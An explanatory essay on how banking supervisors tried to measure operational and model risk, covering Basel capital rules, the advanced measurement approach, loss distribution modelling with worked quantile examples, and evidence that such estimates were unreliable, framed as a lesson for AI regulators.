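# Banking supervisors' attempts to measure operational and model risk, and what they show AI regulators

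## Bank capital, supervision and two risks that are hard to measure

Operational risk is the risk that a bank loses money because its processes, staff or computer systems fail, or because of an outside event. Model risk is the risk of harm from decisions that rest on a wrong or misused model. Bank supervisors, the public officials who check that banks operate safely, have worked on both for more than two decades. For operational risk, they let large banks use statistical models to calculate their own capital needs, under an option called the advanced measurement approach (AMA), and later withdrew the option. For model risk, US supervisors asked banks for sound procedures but never for a number. Their main text was a 2011 letter, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve replaced it in April 2026 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, or SR 26-2.

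### Capital and risk-weighted assets

A bank funds most of its loans and investments with borrowed money, mainly deposits. The rest is capital, which is mostly money paid in by shareholders and profits the bank has kept. When loans go bad, shareholders bear the loss first, and depositors are in danger only once the capital is gone. A capital requirement sets the minimum amount of this funding a bank must have; it does not require the bank to set cash aside.

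The Basel Committee, a body of central banks and bank supervisors, sets the international minimum. It has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, a page by the Polish financial supervisor, KNF. Under the Committee's *Charter*, its decisions have no legal force. Members agree on standards by consensus and commit to putting them into their own countries' law, where they may go beyond the minimum.

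The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* set total capital at no less than 8% of risk-weighted assets. Common equity, the part that absorbs losses most reliably, must be at least 4.5%. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's exposures scaled by their measured risk. The standardised method, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which provides the Committee's secretariat, multiplies the amount of a loan by a risk weight. A €100 loan with a weight of 50% adds €50 to risk-weighted assets.

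Operational risk has no loan amount to multiply by a risk weight, so a bank starts with the capital charge. Under the Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, it computes the charge in euros and then multiplies it by 12.5 to get risk-weighted assets, 8% of which equals the original charge.

The Committee's own worked example shows how the pieces add up. Its figures have no unit; here they stand for billions of euros.

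| Risk-weighted assets | With the bank's own models, where allowed | With standard formulas only |
|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (borrowers fail to pay) | 62 | 124 |
| Market risk (prices move against the bank) | 2 | 4 |
| Operational risk | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 76 | 140 |

Using the first column alone, the bank would need capital of 8% of €76 billion, or €6.08 billion, of which €0.96 billion is for operational risk. But the Basel Committee limits how far models can lower the total by setting a floor at 72.5% of the standard total, which here is €101.5 billion. The bank must use the higher figure, so it needs €8.12 billion. The operational risk line is the same in both columns because the current standard has a single formula for that risk and does not allow banks to use their own models. Banks can still use models for credit and market risk, subject to the floor, which the Committee says is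 needed to reduce excessive variability between banks' figures.

Calculations of this kind belong to Pillar 1, the minimum capital requirement set by a formula or an approved model. The name comes from the Basel II standards of 2004, which arranged bank oversight in three pillars and introduced the first capital charges for operational risk, according to the Toronto Centre's *Pillar 2 and Beyond*. Pillar 3 is public disclosure. Pillar 2 is the supervisor's judgement about an individual bank, and the Basel Committee's *Supervisory review process* directs it especially at risks that Pillar 1 does not fully capture. The bank assesses how much capital its risks require, and the supervisor reviews the assessment and steps in if it is unsatisfactory. Two supervisors may well disagree about the same bank, and the Basel Committee's *Application guidance* acknowledges that supervision "is not an exact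 science" and that some discretion is inevitable. Operational risk has a Pillar 1 charge, but model risk has no separate one and is left mostly to judgement.

### Examiners, rules and guidance

Three federal agencies supervise banks in the United States. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, oversees the companies that own banks, along with state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, oversees national banks and federal savings associations. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises insured state banks outside the Federal Reserve System.

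Supervisors' examiners work inside banks and can see confidential records. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*, they review a bank's activities, risk management and financial condition and give it a confidential rating, generally every 12 to 18 months if the bank is in satisfactory condition. They examine the largest banks several times a year. If examiners find a deficiency that threatens a bank's safety, they send its managers and directors a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a confidential written demand to fix it. For more serious deficiencies, the agency can lower the bank's rating or bring an enforcement action. At the end of 2025, US banking organisations with less than $100 billion in assets had 1,161 outstanding MRAs from the Federal Reserve, and the largest category was information technology and operational risk.

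An examiner's power to insist on something depends on whether the demand rests on a rule or on guidance. A rule, or regulation, carries out an act of Congress and binds banks by law. Guidance sets out what an agency expects or regards as good practice, and creates no legal obligation. The Federal Reserve's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), itself a rule, bars examiners from criticising a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance, in a Matter Requiring Attention (MRA) or otherwise, but lets them point to guidance for examples of sound conduct. Banking trade associations supported the change. Two public interest groups opposed it, and one argued that supervisors must be able to act on imprudent practices before these become violations of law.

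Capital requirements are rules once a country has adopted them, whereas the US texts on model risk are guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (the full text of SR 26-2) states that supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. The agencies can still act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

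Events of 2026 show how differently rules and guidance are made. The OCC and the FDIC proposed a rule in October 2025 to narrow the grounds for MRAs, received 36 comments and issued the final rule in August 2026, with effect from 2 November. Under the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), an examiner may now issue an MRA only for a violation of banking law or for an imprudent practice that has materially harmed the bank's financial condition, can reasonably be expected to do so, or can reasonably be expected to put the deposit insurance fund at material risk. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026), the Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance. The Fed needed only a four-page memorandum to staff, Guynn and Williams's *Updated Statement of Supervisory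 Operating Principles* (2026), which replaced one less than six months old.

The new standards matter for risks that are hard to measure. An examiner at the Federal Reserve who wants to issue an MRA on safety grounds must now find either actual significant harm or "a significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's finances. Guynn and Williams tell staff to estimate both the probability and the severity in good faith, with enough evidence to make the estimate plausible, so supervisory judgement now requires a rough measurement. Opponents of the OCC and FDIC rule objected that it disregarded operational risk, and some added that weak policies and procedures can be early signs of financial trouble. The two agencies answered in the Federal Register (2026) that the commenters had not demonstrated this link and that it did not match supervisory experience. That reply is weak where losses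 are rare, because few examiners will have seen one develop.

### What the two risks are

The Basel Committee defines operational risk as the risk of loss because a bank's own procedures, staff or systems are inadequate or fail, or because of events outside the bank. The definition includes legal risk but excludes strategic and reputational risk. The standard example is Barings, a British bank that went bankrupt in 1995 after a rogue trader placed bets in Asian markets and hid the contracts from his managers. In *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016) trace the term's popularity to that collapse. People in the industry at first used the term for any risk other than market or credit risk, which did little to help anyone manage it. Falling prices caused the losses at Barings, but the bank's controls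 had failed, and the present standard counts such losses as operational even where market risk plays a part.

Operational risk includes legal risk, which makes the category much larger than its name suggests. The Basel Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for operational risk* includes fines, penalties and private settlements in legal risk. *Bank Capital for Operational Risk* (Ames, Schuermann and Scott, 2015) cites a single settlement of $25 billion between US states and five large mortgage servicers as part of the legal aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis.

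The Federal Reserve currently defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences associated with models", including the consequences of decisions based on a model's output. Suppose a bank uses data from a decade in which house prices only rose to estimate how many homeowners will default. When prices fall, the estimate will be too low, and the bank will already have lent too much at too low an interest rate. Under the same definition, a sound model also carries high model risk if someone misapplies it, for instance if a manager applies a model built for home loans to office buildings.

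In the Basel categories, model risk is a kind of operational risk. The Committee's list of loss events includes "model errors" under product flaws and "model / system misoperation" under failures in processing transactions, and Ames and colleagues explicitly classify model risk this way. But the Committee tells banks to leave out of their operational loss records any event related to credit risk that their credit risk-weighted assets already reflect. The bank with the faulty mortgage model would probably record a run of bad loans, and its operational loss data would not show that a model was at fault. A supervisor using those data to measure the harm from models would therefore miss some of it.

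### Quantiles, and why the data run out

Measuring a risk for capital purposes means estimating a bad outcome, since a bank can cover average losses from its income. The usual tool is a quantile. Imagine that a bank could live through the coming year 1,000 times, and rank the 1,000 yearly losses from smallest to largest. The 99.9% quantile is the loss that only one of those years exceeds. Finance has its own name for a quantile of losses, value-at-risk. Peters and colleagues write the version that banks used for operational risk under the AMA as

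VaR<sub>q</sub>[Z] = inf{ z : Pr[Z > z] ≤ 1 − q }, with q = 0.999.

Here Z is next year's total operational loss, and the formula gives the smallest amount z that Z has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding. It doesn't show how large the loss would be if it exceeded z. The loss could be slightly more than z or ten times as much.

How well anyone can check such a number depends on how often it can be compared with actual losses. For market risk, if a trading desk estimates the 99% quantile of its one-day loss, the loss should exceed the estimate two or three times in a year of about 250 trading days. If it did so twenty-five times, the model would be badly wrong, and the desk would know within months. A 99.9% quantile of yearly losses gives no such feedback. Suppose a bank has ten years of loss records, the period that the Basel standard now requires, and the years are independent of each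 other. If the estimate is right, the chance that no year's loss exceeded it is 0.999 to the tenth power, or about 99%. If the true chance of exceeding it is ten times higher, at 1 in 100 a year, the chance that no year's loss exceeded it is still about 90%, so a clean ten-year record does little to distinguish a good estimate from a poor one.

Market and credit risk are easier to measure than operational risk, and not only because data on them are more frequent. Banks must value every position in their trading books daily, and the Basel Committee allows an instrument in those books only if no legal obstacle prevents the bank from selling or fully hedging it. The size of the exposure is also clear, since a lender owed €1 million on a loan can lose about that much on it. Ames and colleagues make these points in arguing that operational risk differs in kind. They note that a bank can close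 out a market position or sell a loan, but it cannot sell its exposure to a dishonest employee, and no contract states how much that employee could cost it. Paying for one lawsuit also does not remove the risk of the next. Two of the three worked for the consultancy Oliver Wyman, and the third was supported by a consulting relationship with State Street, a large bank, so they were close to an industry with an interest in lower capital charges. However, their description of the risk does not depend on that interest, and it fits the Committee's own rules for trading books.

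Credit risk and operational risk differ in degree. Serious credit losses also cluster in rare crises, and the floor on modelled results shows that supervisors doubt credit models too. But lenders see some defaults every year, while a bank has to estimate operational losses that could make it fail, most of which it has never experienced.

When the harm that matters is rare, severe and almost absent from the data, a supervisor can ask banks to estimate the risk or to follow good procedures for managing it. Bank supervisors have tried both. An estimate can go straight into a capital requirement, but the bank that produces it has an interest in keeping it low, and years may pass before events prove it wrong. Asking for good procedures avoids false precision but leaves the supervisor unsure how much risk remains. Regulators of advanced AI face the same problem, with a much shorter history of losses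 to learn from.

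## 1995–2006: A capital charge built on banks' own models

### From leftover category to named risk

Before Basel II, banks faced no separate capital requirement for operational risk. The first Basel Accord, of 1988, required banks to hold 8% capital against credit risk, and supervisors relied on that capital to cover fraud, lawsuits and failed systems too. In *The Invention of Operational Risk*, the accounting scholar Power (2003) finds no rationale for the 8% beyond a rough match with what most banks were already doing.

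Banks complained that the 1988 rules took too little account of differences in risk between banks. In 1996 the Basel Committee let them calculate capital for market risk with in-house models, and it then set out to make the credit risk charge more precise. But a charge that closely matched credit risk would leave little spare capital to cover other risks. The Committee's consultation paper *Operational Risk* (2001) gives this as a reason for a separate operational risk charge, along with banks' growing dependence on outsourcing, complex products and fast-changing technology.

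Power argues that supervisors had to make operational risk a category of its own before people could retell the 1995 collapse of Barings, and a similar scandal at the Japanese bank Daiwa, as examples of it. The usual history starts with Barings. But COSO, an American body that writes standards for internal control, had coined the term "operations risk" in 1991, and the Basel Committee was rethinking the scope of its 1988 rules regardless of the scandals. Power checked the annual reports of ten large banks, a sample he admits was unsystematic, and found only two that mentioned operational risk before 1998. That timing fits the supervisors' calendar, since the Committee surveyed 30 banks on the subject in 1998 and published its first Basel II proposals in June 1999.

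Barings was also an odd basis for the new category, because it was a single ruinous event, while most of the losses banks could count were small and frequent, such as card fraud and payment errors. Power saw some evidence that banks were building their databases around these routine losses, partly because there were enough of them to model.

Banks needed a positive definition of operational risk before they could count losses. In 2001 the Basel Committee adopted an early version of the present definition from the industry. It covered "direct or indirect" losses, a phrase that the Committee later dropped. The definition is based on the causes of losses, but the Committee conceded that the modelling of causes had barely begun. It therefore drew up a list of loss types so that banks could at least start collecting data. Banks would count repair costs and payments to third parties as losses,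 but not spending on better controls. Whether to count near misses was still undecided. That autumn, the economist Charles Goodhart began his paper *Operational Risk* (Goodhart, 2001) by remarking that the risk is "extremely hard to define".

### Hopes and objections

The 2001 consultation paper offered three methods. The simplest set a bank's capital charge at a fixed share of its income. The second applied different shares to different business lines. In the third, the "internal measurement approach", a bank fed its own loss data into a framework that supervisors specified. The Committee said a fourth method, in which a bank would model its losses entirely by itself, might become available in the future.

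The Committee intended the charge for a typical bank to fall with each step towards the more advanced methods, because it believed that better risk management and more precise measurement should generally earn a lower requirement. A bank that had moved up could not move back. The Committee also hoped that the prospect of a lower charge would push banks to collect loss data and share them in industry databases. This approach reflected a theory of supervision that Power calls "enforced self-regulation". The theory holds that banks know their own exposures better than any supervisor can, so supervisors should let banks do the measuring and check how they do it. This had worked tolerably for market risk, where daily results soon expose a bad model. Operational risk offered no such check, and the discount went to banks that adopted a more advanced method, whether or not their risk had fallen.

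The Basel Committee also had little data for setting the overall level of the charge. A small sample of banks that already estimated their own capital needs attributed an average of 20% of those needs to operational risk. "In the absence of loss data", the Committee took 20% of current minimum capital as its provisional target and calculated the percentage of income needed to reach it. It later cut the benchmark to 12%, according to Power.

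The banking industry "loudly opposed" the charge, American Banker reported in *In Survey, Basel Tries to Quantify Operational Risk*. Some academics, who would not have to hold the capital, opposed it too. In *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001), seven researchers, most of them at the London School of Economics, told the Committee that operational risk modelling was "not possible given current databases and technology". They expected better data collection to help little, because rare, very large losses depend on many economic and business conditions at once, which would make next year's risk hard to estimate well "even with first-class data". They were particularly concerned about litigation, since a bank may not know for years what a past mistake will cost. They also pointed to an imbalance, greatest in poorer countries, between banks, which had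 hired teams of statisticians, and the supervisors who would have to judge those teams' work.

They also asked why supervisors should require capital for this risk at all. Capital rules exist to stop one bank's failure from spreading to others. Market and credit losses hit many banks together, whereas most operational losses are "purely idiosyncratic" and fall on the bank's own owners and creditors. This argument has held up less well than the one about data. The $25 billion mortgage settlement covered five large US lenders at once, for the same practices. The argument applies better to a rogue trader than to legal risk, which the Committee had included in its definition of operational risk.

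Daníelsson and colleagues also suspected that the operational risk charge was meant to replace some of the capital that banks would no longer need under new models for credit and market risk. If that was the purpose, they wrote, the Committee should say so and avoid the complexity. Goodhart, one of the seven who wrote the paper, repeated the accusation under his own name, and Power quotes him calling the new emphasis on operational risk "partly just a smokescreen". The suspicion was reasonable. The Committee had explained that more precise credit charges would shrink the general capital cushion, and Power notes that its trial calculations in 2002 were meant both to keep total capital in the banking system stable and to see whether banks on the advanced methods would get a lower charge.

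A paper from the ICMA Centre, a finance school at the University of Reading, was even harsher. *A Constructive Review of Basel's Proposals on Operational Risk* calls the proposed methods poorly defined and, so far as anyone could understand them, "misconceived". It also finds that in the vast majority of cases operational risk has a negligible effect compared with credit, market or general business risk.

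Power was more interested in what people wanted the numbers for than in whether they could be right. Those he calls "calculative idealists" wanted operational risk to be measured like market risk, with good frequency data and a figure that represented the true economic cost. "Calculative pragmatists", many of them from auditing and internal control, used risk scores to direct managers' attention and did not claim they were exact. Basel II accommodated both approaches. Its supervisory review suited the pragmatists, but its minimum capital requirement had to be an amount of money, so a score that only guided attention was not enough.

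Power also thought that incentives could distort the data. If a reported loss raises a department's capital charge, its managers have a reason to hide it or present it as a credit or market loss. Others may exaggerate losses to win a larger budget. Because data were scarcest for the rare, severe events that mattered most, banks would also have to use one another's records, which undercut the purpose of measuring each bank's own risk.

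The Basel Committee went ahead, and in September 2001 its risk management group published a further paper for comment, *Regulatory Treatment of Operational Risk* (2001). The Basel II framework followed in June 2004, and *Basel II* (2006) combined it with the older rules still in force. The 2004 framework allowed any bank that could satisfy its supervisor to use a model of its own design, an option the 2001 proposal had treated only as a possibility for the future.

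### The two simple methods

Under the basic indicator approach, a bank's capital charge is 15% of its average gross income over three years:

K = 0.15 × (sum of positive annual gross income over the past three years) ÷ n

Here n is the number of those years in which gross income was positive. The Basel Committee's *Basic indicator approach* (2019), a later edition of the Basel II rules, defines gross income as net interest income plus net non-interest income, before the bank deducts operating expenses or provisions for bad loans. Banks did not have to meet any conditions to use the method.

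The older standardised approach (a different formula from the one that replaced the models in 2017) splits gross income among eight business lines and applies a percentage, called beta, to each. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* (2019) gives these values:

| Beta | Business lines |
|---|---|
| 12% | Retail banking, asset management, retail brokerage |
| 15% | Commercial banking, agency services (such as holding securities for clients) |
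| 18% | Corporate finance, trading and sales, payment and settlement |

The charge is again a three-year average:

K = ⅓ × Σ<sub>years</sub> max(β<sub>1</sub>GI<sub>1</sub> + … + β<sub>8</sub>GI<sub>8</sub>, 0)

GI<sub>1</sub> to GI<sub>8</sub> are the gross incomes of the eight lines in a given year. Suppose a bank earns €100 million every year, €60 million from retail banking and €40 million from trading. Its charge is 12% of €60 million plus 18% of €40 million, or €14.4 million, compared with €15 million under the basic indicator approach.

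The two formulas treat a year of negative gross income differently. A bank whose only business is commercial banking might have gross income of €100 million, minus €20 million and €140 million in three successive years. The basic indicator approach leaves out the negative year, so the average is €120 million and the charge, at 15%, is €18 million. The standardised approach uses the same 15% as its beta for commercial banking, but it counts the negative year as zero and still divides by three, so the charge is €12 million. The Committee knew that negative income could distort the result and told supervisors to consider intervening when it did.

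Both formulas use gross income as a proxy for the scale of a bank's operations and so, the Committee reasoned, for the likely scale of its operational losses. Neither formula accounts for the bank's past losses or the quality of its controls. A bank that halved its fraud losses would get no reduction in its charge, and if the improvement raised its income, the charge would go up. The advanced approach was meant to fix this.

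### What the advanced measurement approach required

Under the AMA, a bank's capital requirement equals the figure that its own measurement system produces, provided that the supervisor has approved the system. The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019), which carries over the Basel II text, prescribes neither a method nor a statistical distribution, on the ground that methods were still evolving. Its soundness standard requires the figure to be comparable to a 99.9% quantile over one year, and the bank to show that its approach captures severe losses at the far end, or "tail", of the distribution. The Committee took this standard from its rules for credit risk models, and the text offers no evidence that operational loss data could support it.

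The rule came with organisational conditions. The bank needed an independent operational risk function, an actively involved board, regular reports to senior managers and regular audits. It had to use the model in its daily management and allocate capital among its business lines in a way that encouraged them to reduce their risk. The supervisor monitored the system for an initial period before the bank could rely on it. The AMA therefore already combined a modelled capital charge with much of the procedural supervision that US agencies would later apply to model risk.

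For the number, banks sorted their losses into a grid of the eight business lines and seven event types, which makes 56 cells. The event types are:

- internal fraud
- external fraud
- employment practices and workplace safety
- clients, products and business practices
- damage to physical assets
- business disruption and system failures
- execution, delivery and process management

A forged cheque in a retail branch falls under external fraud in retail banking, and a mistyped order on a trading desk falls under execution in trading and sales. Other cases are less clear. Ames and colleagues ask whether the rigging of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, was internal fraud or a bad business practice. The same loss may barely change the capital figure if it is assigned to one cell and greatly increase it if assigned to another. The Committee required banks to be able to map their loss records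 to the grid but let them decide how far to use it in their models. Banks often merged cells that had too few losses.

Every model had to draw on four inputs. The first was the bank's own losses, which tied the estimate to its experience. A bank needed at least five years of records, or three when it first adopted the AMA, and could ignore losses below a modest threshold. The Basel Committee suggested €10,000.

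Five years of one bank's history will seldom include a catastrophic loss, so the Committee also required external data, especially when a bank had reason to believe it was exposed to rare, severe losses. Ames and colleagues describe two sources. Commercial databases gather losses from newspapers and other public records. They include enough detail for an analyst to judge whether a similar loss could happen elsewhere, but they miss losses that banks keep from becoming public. Industry consortia collect losses directly from their members. The largest, ORX, began in 2002 and by 2015 held about 350,000 loss events above €20,000 from 65 firms. It removes the details of how each loss happened to protect its members' identities, so analysts could rarely get both a complete record of losses and the context needed to interpret them.

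The third input, scenario analysis, was for losses that nobody had yet recorded. Experienced managers and risk experts would describe plausible severe events and estimate their cost, and the bank might turn their answers into the parameters of a loss distribution. They would also consider what might happen if several large losses came at once. The fourth input covered the business environment and internal controls. A bank that has just replaced a faulty payments system, or doubled its trading volume, has changed its risk in ways that its past losses don't reflect. The Committee wanted the capital figure to rise or fall quickly in response to such changes.

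The Basel Committee let each bank decide how to weight the four inputs, provided the bank could explain and document its choice. It acknowledged that in business lines with heavy-tailed losses and few observations, an estimate of the 99.9% quantile based mainly on loss data could be "unreliable", and that scenarios and control factors might then play a larger part. Those were the business lines where a catastrophic loss was most likely. There the statistical standard would depend largely on the judgement of the bank's own staff, who were to compare their assessments with actual losses "over time".

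The capital requirement covered both expected and unexpected losses, unless the bank could show that it already accounted for expected losses, for example in its budgets. A bank could also reduce the requirement by up to 20% to reflect its insurance.

Basel made the AMA optional, but US regulators required large banks to use it, as Ames and colleagues point out. When the Committee published a survey of practices among banks aiming to use the AMA, its chairman, Nout Wellink, still called operational risk measurement "relatively new and rapidly evolving", according to Investment Executive's *Basel paper addresses risk management practices*.

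### The loss distribution approach, step by step

Most AMA banks settled on the loss distribution approach, which comes from insurance. Frachot, Georges and Roncalli (2001), researchers at the French bank Crédit Lyonnais, described it in detail that spring, within months of the consultation paper that had deferred it. An insurer predicts its yearly claims by modelling how many there will be and how large each will be, then combining the two. The bank does the same with its losses in each cell of the grid.

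It starts with frequency. The number of losses in a year, N, usually follows a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a steady average rate λ:

Pr[N = k] = e<sup>−λ</sup> λ<sup>k</sup> / k!

The best estimate of λ is the average number of losses per year in the records. With λ = 10, about 94% of years will have between 5 and 16 losses. If the yearly counts vary more than this, the bank can use a negative binomial distribution, which allows a wider spread.

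Severity, the size X of a single loss, is harder. A common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows the familiar bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Half of all losses are then smaller than e<sup>μ</sup>, while σ determines how far the large ones stretch out. Many banks modelled only the ordinary losses this way and used a generalised Pareto distribution for those above some high threshold u:

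Pr[X > x | X > u] = (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)<sup>−1/ξ</sup>

β sets the scale and ξ the weight of the tail. A theorem in extreme value theory supports using this formula, because it shows that losses above a high enough threshold approximately follow it for a wide class of distributions. The theorem does not specify what the threshold should be. *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (Horbenko, Ruckdeschel and Bae, 2010) explains that a higher threshold makes the formula more accurate but leaves fewer losses to fit it to. The paper also cites evidence that the tails are so heavy that a single bank's losses have infinite variance, and that losses pooled from many banks may not even have a mean. If the mean does not exist, the average of the recorded losses never settles on a fixed value, however many the bank collects.

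The bank then combines frequency and severity, normally assuming they are independent. The total loss for one cell is L = X<sub>1</sub> + X<sub>2</sub> + … + X<sub>N</sub>, where both the number of losses and their sizes are random. The distribution of L has no convenient formula, so the bank simulates it. To simulate one year, a computer draws a number of losses from the frequency distribution, say 12, then draws 12 loss sizes from the severity distribution and adds them up. It repeats this perhaps a million times.

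The Basel Committee told banks to calculate a risk measure for each cell and add these up to get a figure for the whole institution, unless they could satisfy the supervisor that they had a sound estimate of how losses in different cells move together. Daníelsson and colleagues had warned in 2001 that addition can understate the total when risks are heavy-tailed, even though it seems to assume that every cell has its worst year at once. Suppose each of two independent cells has a 0.09% chance of losing €100 million in a year and otherwise loses nothing. Each cell's 99.9% quantile is zero, because the chance of a loss is below 0.1%, so the two quantiles add up to zero. But the chance that at least one cell suffers the loss is about 0.18%, so the 99.9% quantile for the two together is €100 million.

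Banks that had permission to model the dependence between cells could instead simulate all the cells jointly and add up the losses for each simulated year. They then took the 99.9% quantile of these yearly totals and subtracted any deductions for expected losses and insurance to get the capital requirement.

### A worked example

A single cell might have an average of 10 losses a year, with lognormal severities in euros (μ = 10, σ = 2.5). The median loss is then e<sup>10</sup>, or about €22,000. Peters and colleagues use these values for the rare, heavy losses of a small simulated bank. Their bank also has 990 minor losses a year averaging €10,000 each, which this example omits.

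A shortcut makes simulation unnecessary here. For heavy-tailed losses of the kind that mathematicians call subexponential, which include the lognormal, a very high yearly total almost always comes from one enormous loss and hardly ever from an accumulation of middling ones. The chance that the year's total exceeds some very large amount z is therefore close to the expected number of single losses above z:

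Pr[Z > z] ≈ λ × Pr[X > z]

The bank wants the left side to be 0.001, so with λ = 10, the chance that any one loss exceeds z must be 0.001 ÷ 10, or 1 in 10,000. The yearly 99.9% quantile is approximately the 99.99% quantile of a single loss. Horbenko and colleagues credit this single-loss approximation to a 2005 paper by Böcker and Klüppelberg.

On the standard bell curve, the point that only 1 draw in 10,000 exceeds lies 3.719 standard deviations above the mean. Converting from logarithms back to euros gives

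capital ≈ exp(μ + σ × 3.719) = exp(10 + 2.5 × 3.719) ≈ €240 million.

The approximation ignores the other losses in that extreme year, but the average yearly total is only about €5 million, so including them would change little. The capital figure is nearly fifty times that average and about 11,000 times the median loss.

If σ is 2.8 and everything else stays the same, the estimate rises to exp(10 + 2.8 × 3.719), or about €733 million, so a 12% increase in σ triples the capital requirement.

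| | σ = 2.5 | σ = 2.8 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median loss | €22,000 | €22,000 | 1.0 |
| Loss that 1 in 20 exceeds | €1.3 million | €2.2 million | 1.6 |
| Average yearly total | €5.0 million | €11.1 million | 2.2 |
| Loss that 1 in 10,000 exceeds (the capital estimate) | €240 million | €733 million | 3.1 |

Capital is very sensitive to the tail parameter σ because the formula multiplies σ by 3.719 inside an exponent, so each additional 0.1 in σ raises capital by about 45%. At the median, the multiplier would be zero and σ would have no effect. The multiplier grows as the quantile moves further into the tail, and the 99.9% standard requires a quantile very far out.

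The other inputs have much less effect on the capital estimate. If the bank had 20 losses a year instead of 10, the estimate would rise by about 54%, to €369 million. If every loss were twice as large, the estimate would double. Under the basic indicator approach, a charge of €240 million corresponds to an average gross income of €1.6 billion, and a charge of €733 million to €4.9 billion, so the change in σ raises capital as much as tripling the bank's income would.

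Yet the two versions of the cell would look much alike to the people running it, because they have the same number of losses and the same typical loss. They differ mainly in losses so large that the bank has probably never had one. At 10 losses a year, a loss beyond the 1-in-10,000 mark occurs about once in a thousand years. The five years of records that the AMA required would contain about 50 losses, too few to tell a σ of 2.5 from one of 2.8 with any confidence.

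## 2006–2015: Evidence that the estimates were unreliable

By 2013, major banks in most parts of the world had approval to use the AMA, but the method behind their models was still in dispute (Shevchenko and Peters, 2013, *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II*). The critics included academics, Federal Reserve economists and the banks' own modellers. Much of their evidence concerns the problem in the worked example, where a bank has to use the smaller losses in its records to estimate larger ones it has never had.

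### What a hundred losses can reveal

The cell in the worked example has 10 losses a year, so ten years of records contain about 100. The bank estimates σ, the tail parameter, from how widely those losses are spread. If the losses are lognormal, the standard error of the estimate is about σ/√(2n), where n is the number of losses. With σ = 2.5 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.18, and the 95% interval for σ runs from about 2.15 to 2.85. The capital formula gives €66 million at the low end of that interval and €870 million at the high end, compared with the correct figure of €240 million.

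More data help slowly, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of n:

| Years of records | Losses | 95% interval for σ | Capital estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (the AMA minimum) | 50 | 2.01 to 2.99 | €39 million to €1.5 billion |
| 10 | 100 | 2.15 to 2.85 | €66 million to €870 million |
| 40 | 400 | 2.33 to 2.67 | €126 million to €458 million |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2.39 to 2.61 | €160 million to €361 million |

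Even these ranges are too narrow, because the bank must also estimate μ, which widens the ten-year range to roughly €60 million to €950 million. The table also assumes that the bank recorded every loss, but most banks ignored losses below a threshold. Shevchenko and Temnov (2009), in *Modeling operational risk data reported above a time-varying threshold*, point out that missing data generally increase the uncertainty. Without the small losses, a curve with a low typical loss and a long tail can look much like one with a higher typical loss and a shorter tail.

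Ames and colleagues found this problem in real data. They fitted a lognormal distribution to the losses in one cell at an unnamed US bank, scoring each pair of μ and σ by how likely it made the recorded losses. The scores formed a long, nearly flat ridge rather than the single sharp peak that ample data would produce, and capital figures of $500 million, $1 billion and $5 billion fitted the data about equally well. One cell chosen as an illustration proves little about banks in general, but the tenfold spread is no wider than the spread in the table's ten-year row, which assumes ideal data.

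Simulation adds its own error. A bank needs many millions of simulated years to get a reasonably precise 99.9% quantile, according to *Fast, Accurate, Straightforward Extreme Quantiles of Compound Loss Distributions* (2016). In the worked example, 10,000 simulated years would leave a margin of about 40% either way, and a million years would cut it to about 4%. A bank can reduce this error by running its computers for longer, but it can reduce the error in σ only by waiting for more losses.

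### How much data the standard would need

A bank could avoid relying on a fitted curve by reading the quantile directly from its records, if it had enough of them. Shevchenko and Peters calculate how many losses that would take:

n = 4p(1 − p) / (ε f(q) q)²

Here q is the quantile at level p, f(q) is the density of losses at that point, and ε is the acceptable error (two standard deviations) as a share of q. Because the density is in the denominator, the number of losses needed grows quickly where losses are sparse. For lognormal losses with σ = 2, a bank would need 140,986 losses to estimate the 99.9% quantile of a single loss to within 10%. With 1,000 losses, the margin of error would be 118% of the quantile.

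The capital standard is stricter because it applies to the yearly total. A bank with 10 losses a year needs to estimate the 99.99% quantile of a single loss, as in the worked example. Under the formula, this requires about a million losses, or 100,000 years of records. Shevchenko and Peters note that even the largest external databases do not hold that many. The ORX consortium had about 350,000 losses, spread across all types.

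Banks therefore had to assume a particular curve, which sharply reduces the amount of data needed. If the losses in the worked example are lognormal, about 20,000 of them would bring the capital estimate to within 10%. That is still 2,000 years of the cell's records, and the estimate depends on the lognormal shape holding for losses nobody has seen.

In 2009 Cope, Mignola and colleagues asked, in *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data*, whether banks could meet the 99.9% standard with the loss data then available, either their own or other banks'. They found many of the problems "insurmountable" and suggested changing the rules.

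### The choice of curve

A bank that knew σ exactly could still get the wrong answer by fitting the wrong type of distribution. In the worked lognormal example, 1 loss in 20 exceeds €1.3 million and 1 in 100 exceeds €7.4 million. A Pareto tail, in which the chance of exceeding x falls in proportion to x<sup>−α</sup>, can pass through the same two points if α is about 0.94. The loss that 1 in 10,000 exceeds is then about €970 million, four times the lognormal figure. Among 100 recorded losses, only about five will exceed €1.3 million and one will exceed €7.4 million, far too few to show which curve is right.

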